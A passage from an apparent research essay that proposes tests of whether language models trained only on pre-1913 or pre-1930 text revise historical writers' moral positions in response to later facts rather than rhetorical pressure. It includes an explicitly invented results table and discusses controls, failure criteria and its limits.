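A better test would need a standard other than later opinion, such as what people of the time said would change their minds. Suppose a minister wrote in 1912 that he wanted a national ban on alcohol because it would empty the prisons, and that he would admit his mistake if it didn't. The United States introduced a ban in 1920, and its prisons filled up. By his own standard, he should have changed his mind, whatever anyone now thinks of alcohol.

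Researchers could build a test from many such cases:

1. Find writers from before the cutoff who took a moral position and said what evidence would make them abandon it.
2. Ask people who disagree about these issues today whether later facts met each writer's condition. Keep only the cases on which they agree, and publish the list before running any model.
3. Give a history language model the writer's position and background, but hide the condition.
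4. Teach it the later facts and measure how far its answer moves.

The condition is hidden so that the model has to work out from its knowledge of people like the minister that he cared about prisons, instead of just following an instruction. The writers' books would also have to be kept out of the model's training data. Underwood and colleagues recommend designing historical tests so that developers can exclude particular volumes, and they avoided famous authors in their own test because models may have memorized their work.

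In some of the cases, the writer's reasoning should lead to a conclusion that most people today reject. For example, another writer of 1912 might have said that private cars should be banned if they ever killed 30,000 Americans a year. Cars have killed that many in most years since 1930, yet few people now want to ban them. A model that gave up the ban on alcohol but still allowed cars might simply be moving towards modern opinion. The test should also include writers whose expectations came true, so that a model can't pass by changing the writer's view every time.

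TypewriterLM is a good candidate for these examples because of its 1913 cutoff. The researchers would first need to test it for later information about each subject, since one misdated book about Prohibition could reveal the answer. They should also compare the probabilities it assigns to different positions rather than ask it for an essay, because models trained on old text have done best on this kind of test.

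A current AI would probably have to prepare the lessons and do some of the reasoning. In the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, Owain Evans suggests letting historical models hand difficult work to current ones, as long as nothing leaks back. In this test, later facts should reach the historical model, but later attitudes should not. Two teams with opposite views could write separate lessons. The researchers could also rerun the test without the historical model, telling the current AI only the date. If it reached the same conclusions, the historical model would be contributing nothing.

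Each writer's case also needs comparison lessons. The results in the table are invented. They show the probability that each of two models assigns to the minister still supporting the ban.

| Lesson | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| Facts about prisons after 1920 | 35% | 35% |
| Equally long lesson on unrelated subjects | 66% | 66% |
| Skilled appeal against the ban with no relevant facts | 62% | 33% |

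The facts about prisons shift both models' answers by 31 points more than the unrelated lesson does. But the skilled appeal shifts Model B's answers even further. Model B would pass a test that only measured whether later facts changed its answers, even though it doesn't distinguish reasons from pressure.

Talkie would allow a second version of the test with a 1930 cutoff. Its makers' download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, also offers a useful control, a model with the same design and amount of training computation but trained on the modern web. If the modern model gave the same answers as Talkie before any lesson, the old text would have made no difference. The comparison isn't perfect, because Talkie learned mostly from books and newspapers rather than web pages. Yakura and colleagues note that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff.

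The test should also be run in languages other than English. Liu's Chinese model could be taught what people later discovered about the injuries caused by footbinding, which was common in 1840 and largely disappeared in the early twentieth century. Keeping later writing out of the training data would need special care. Liu's first dating method placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who campaigned against footbinding in the 1890s, in the sixth century.

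For more recent values, researchers could use America in One Room, the deliberative poll of 2019. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2018 could read the participants' briefing material and predict their answers after the weekend of discussion. Those answers come from the right population, and people gave them after hearing both sides. Some participants may have been swayed for bad reasons, though, so this version would test only how well the model predicts people's responses to discussion.

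### Results that would count against the anchor

The method would fail most clearly if the model described the writers well but kept their old conclusions even when given facts that the writers had said would change their minds. Idealization would then preserve the writers' mistakes, and the moral-progress objection would apply to the anchor almost as strongly as to a frozen target.

If a history model behaved like Model B, the early cutoff would offer little protection, because whoever wrote the lessons could decide the outcome. A similar problem would arise if the model's conclusions depended on which team taught it or on the order in which it learned the facts.

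Comparing models with different cutoff dates would test whether an anchor is needed. Suppose models with cutoffs in 1913 and 1930 started with different views on a subject but, after the same lessons, agreed with each other and with the modern twin. That would be evidence that designers could just as well start with living people, because idealization would have removed the difference between the starting points. If the models' views stayed far apart, the date would matter, but that wouldn't show that the earlier date was better. Some of the gap might also come from differences in the models' designs and sources.

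A weak model could fail all of these tests even if idealization worked in principle. The researchers should therefore first test whether each model can predict writers' original positions and reasons, and count failures only from models that can. Current history models might not pass this first test, given Talkie's results on *Chronologic*.

Even a good result would cover only part of moral progress, because people can name the evidence that would change their minds only if they can imagine being wrong. Few slave traders in 1780 would have written down what would change their minds, and for men like the young John Newton, there would be no such statement to check the model against.
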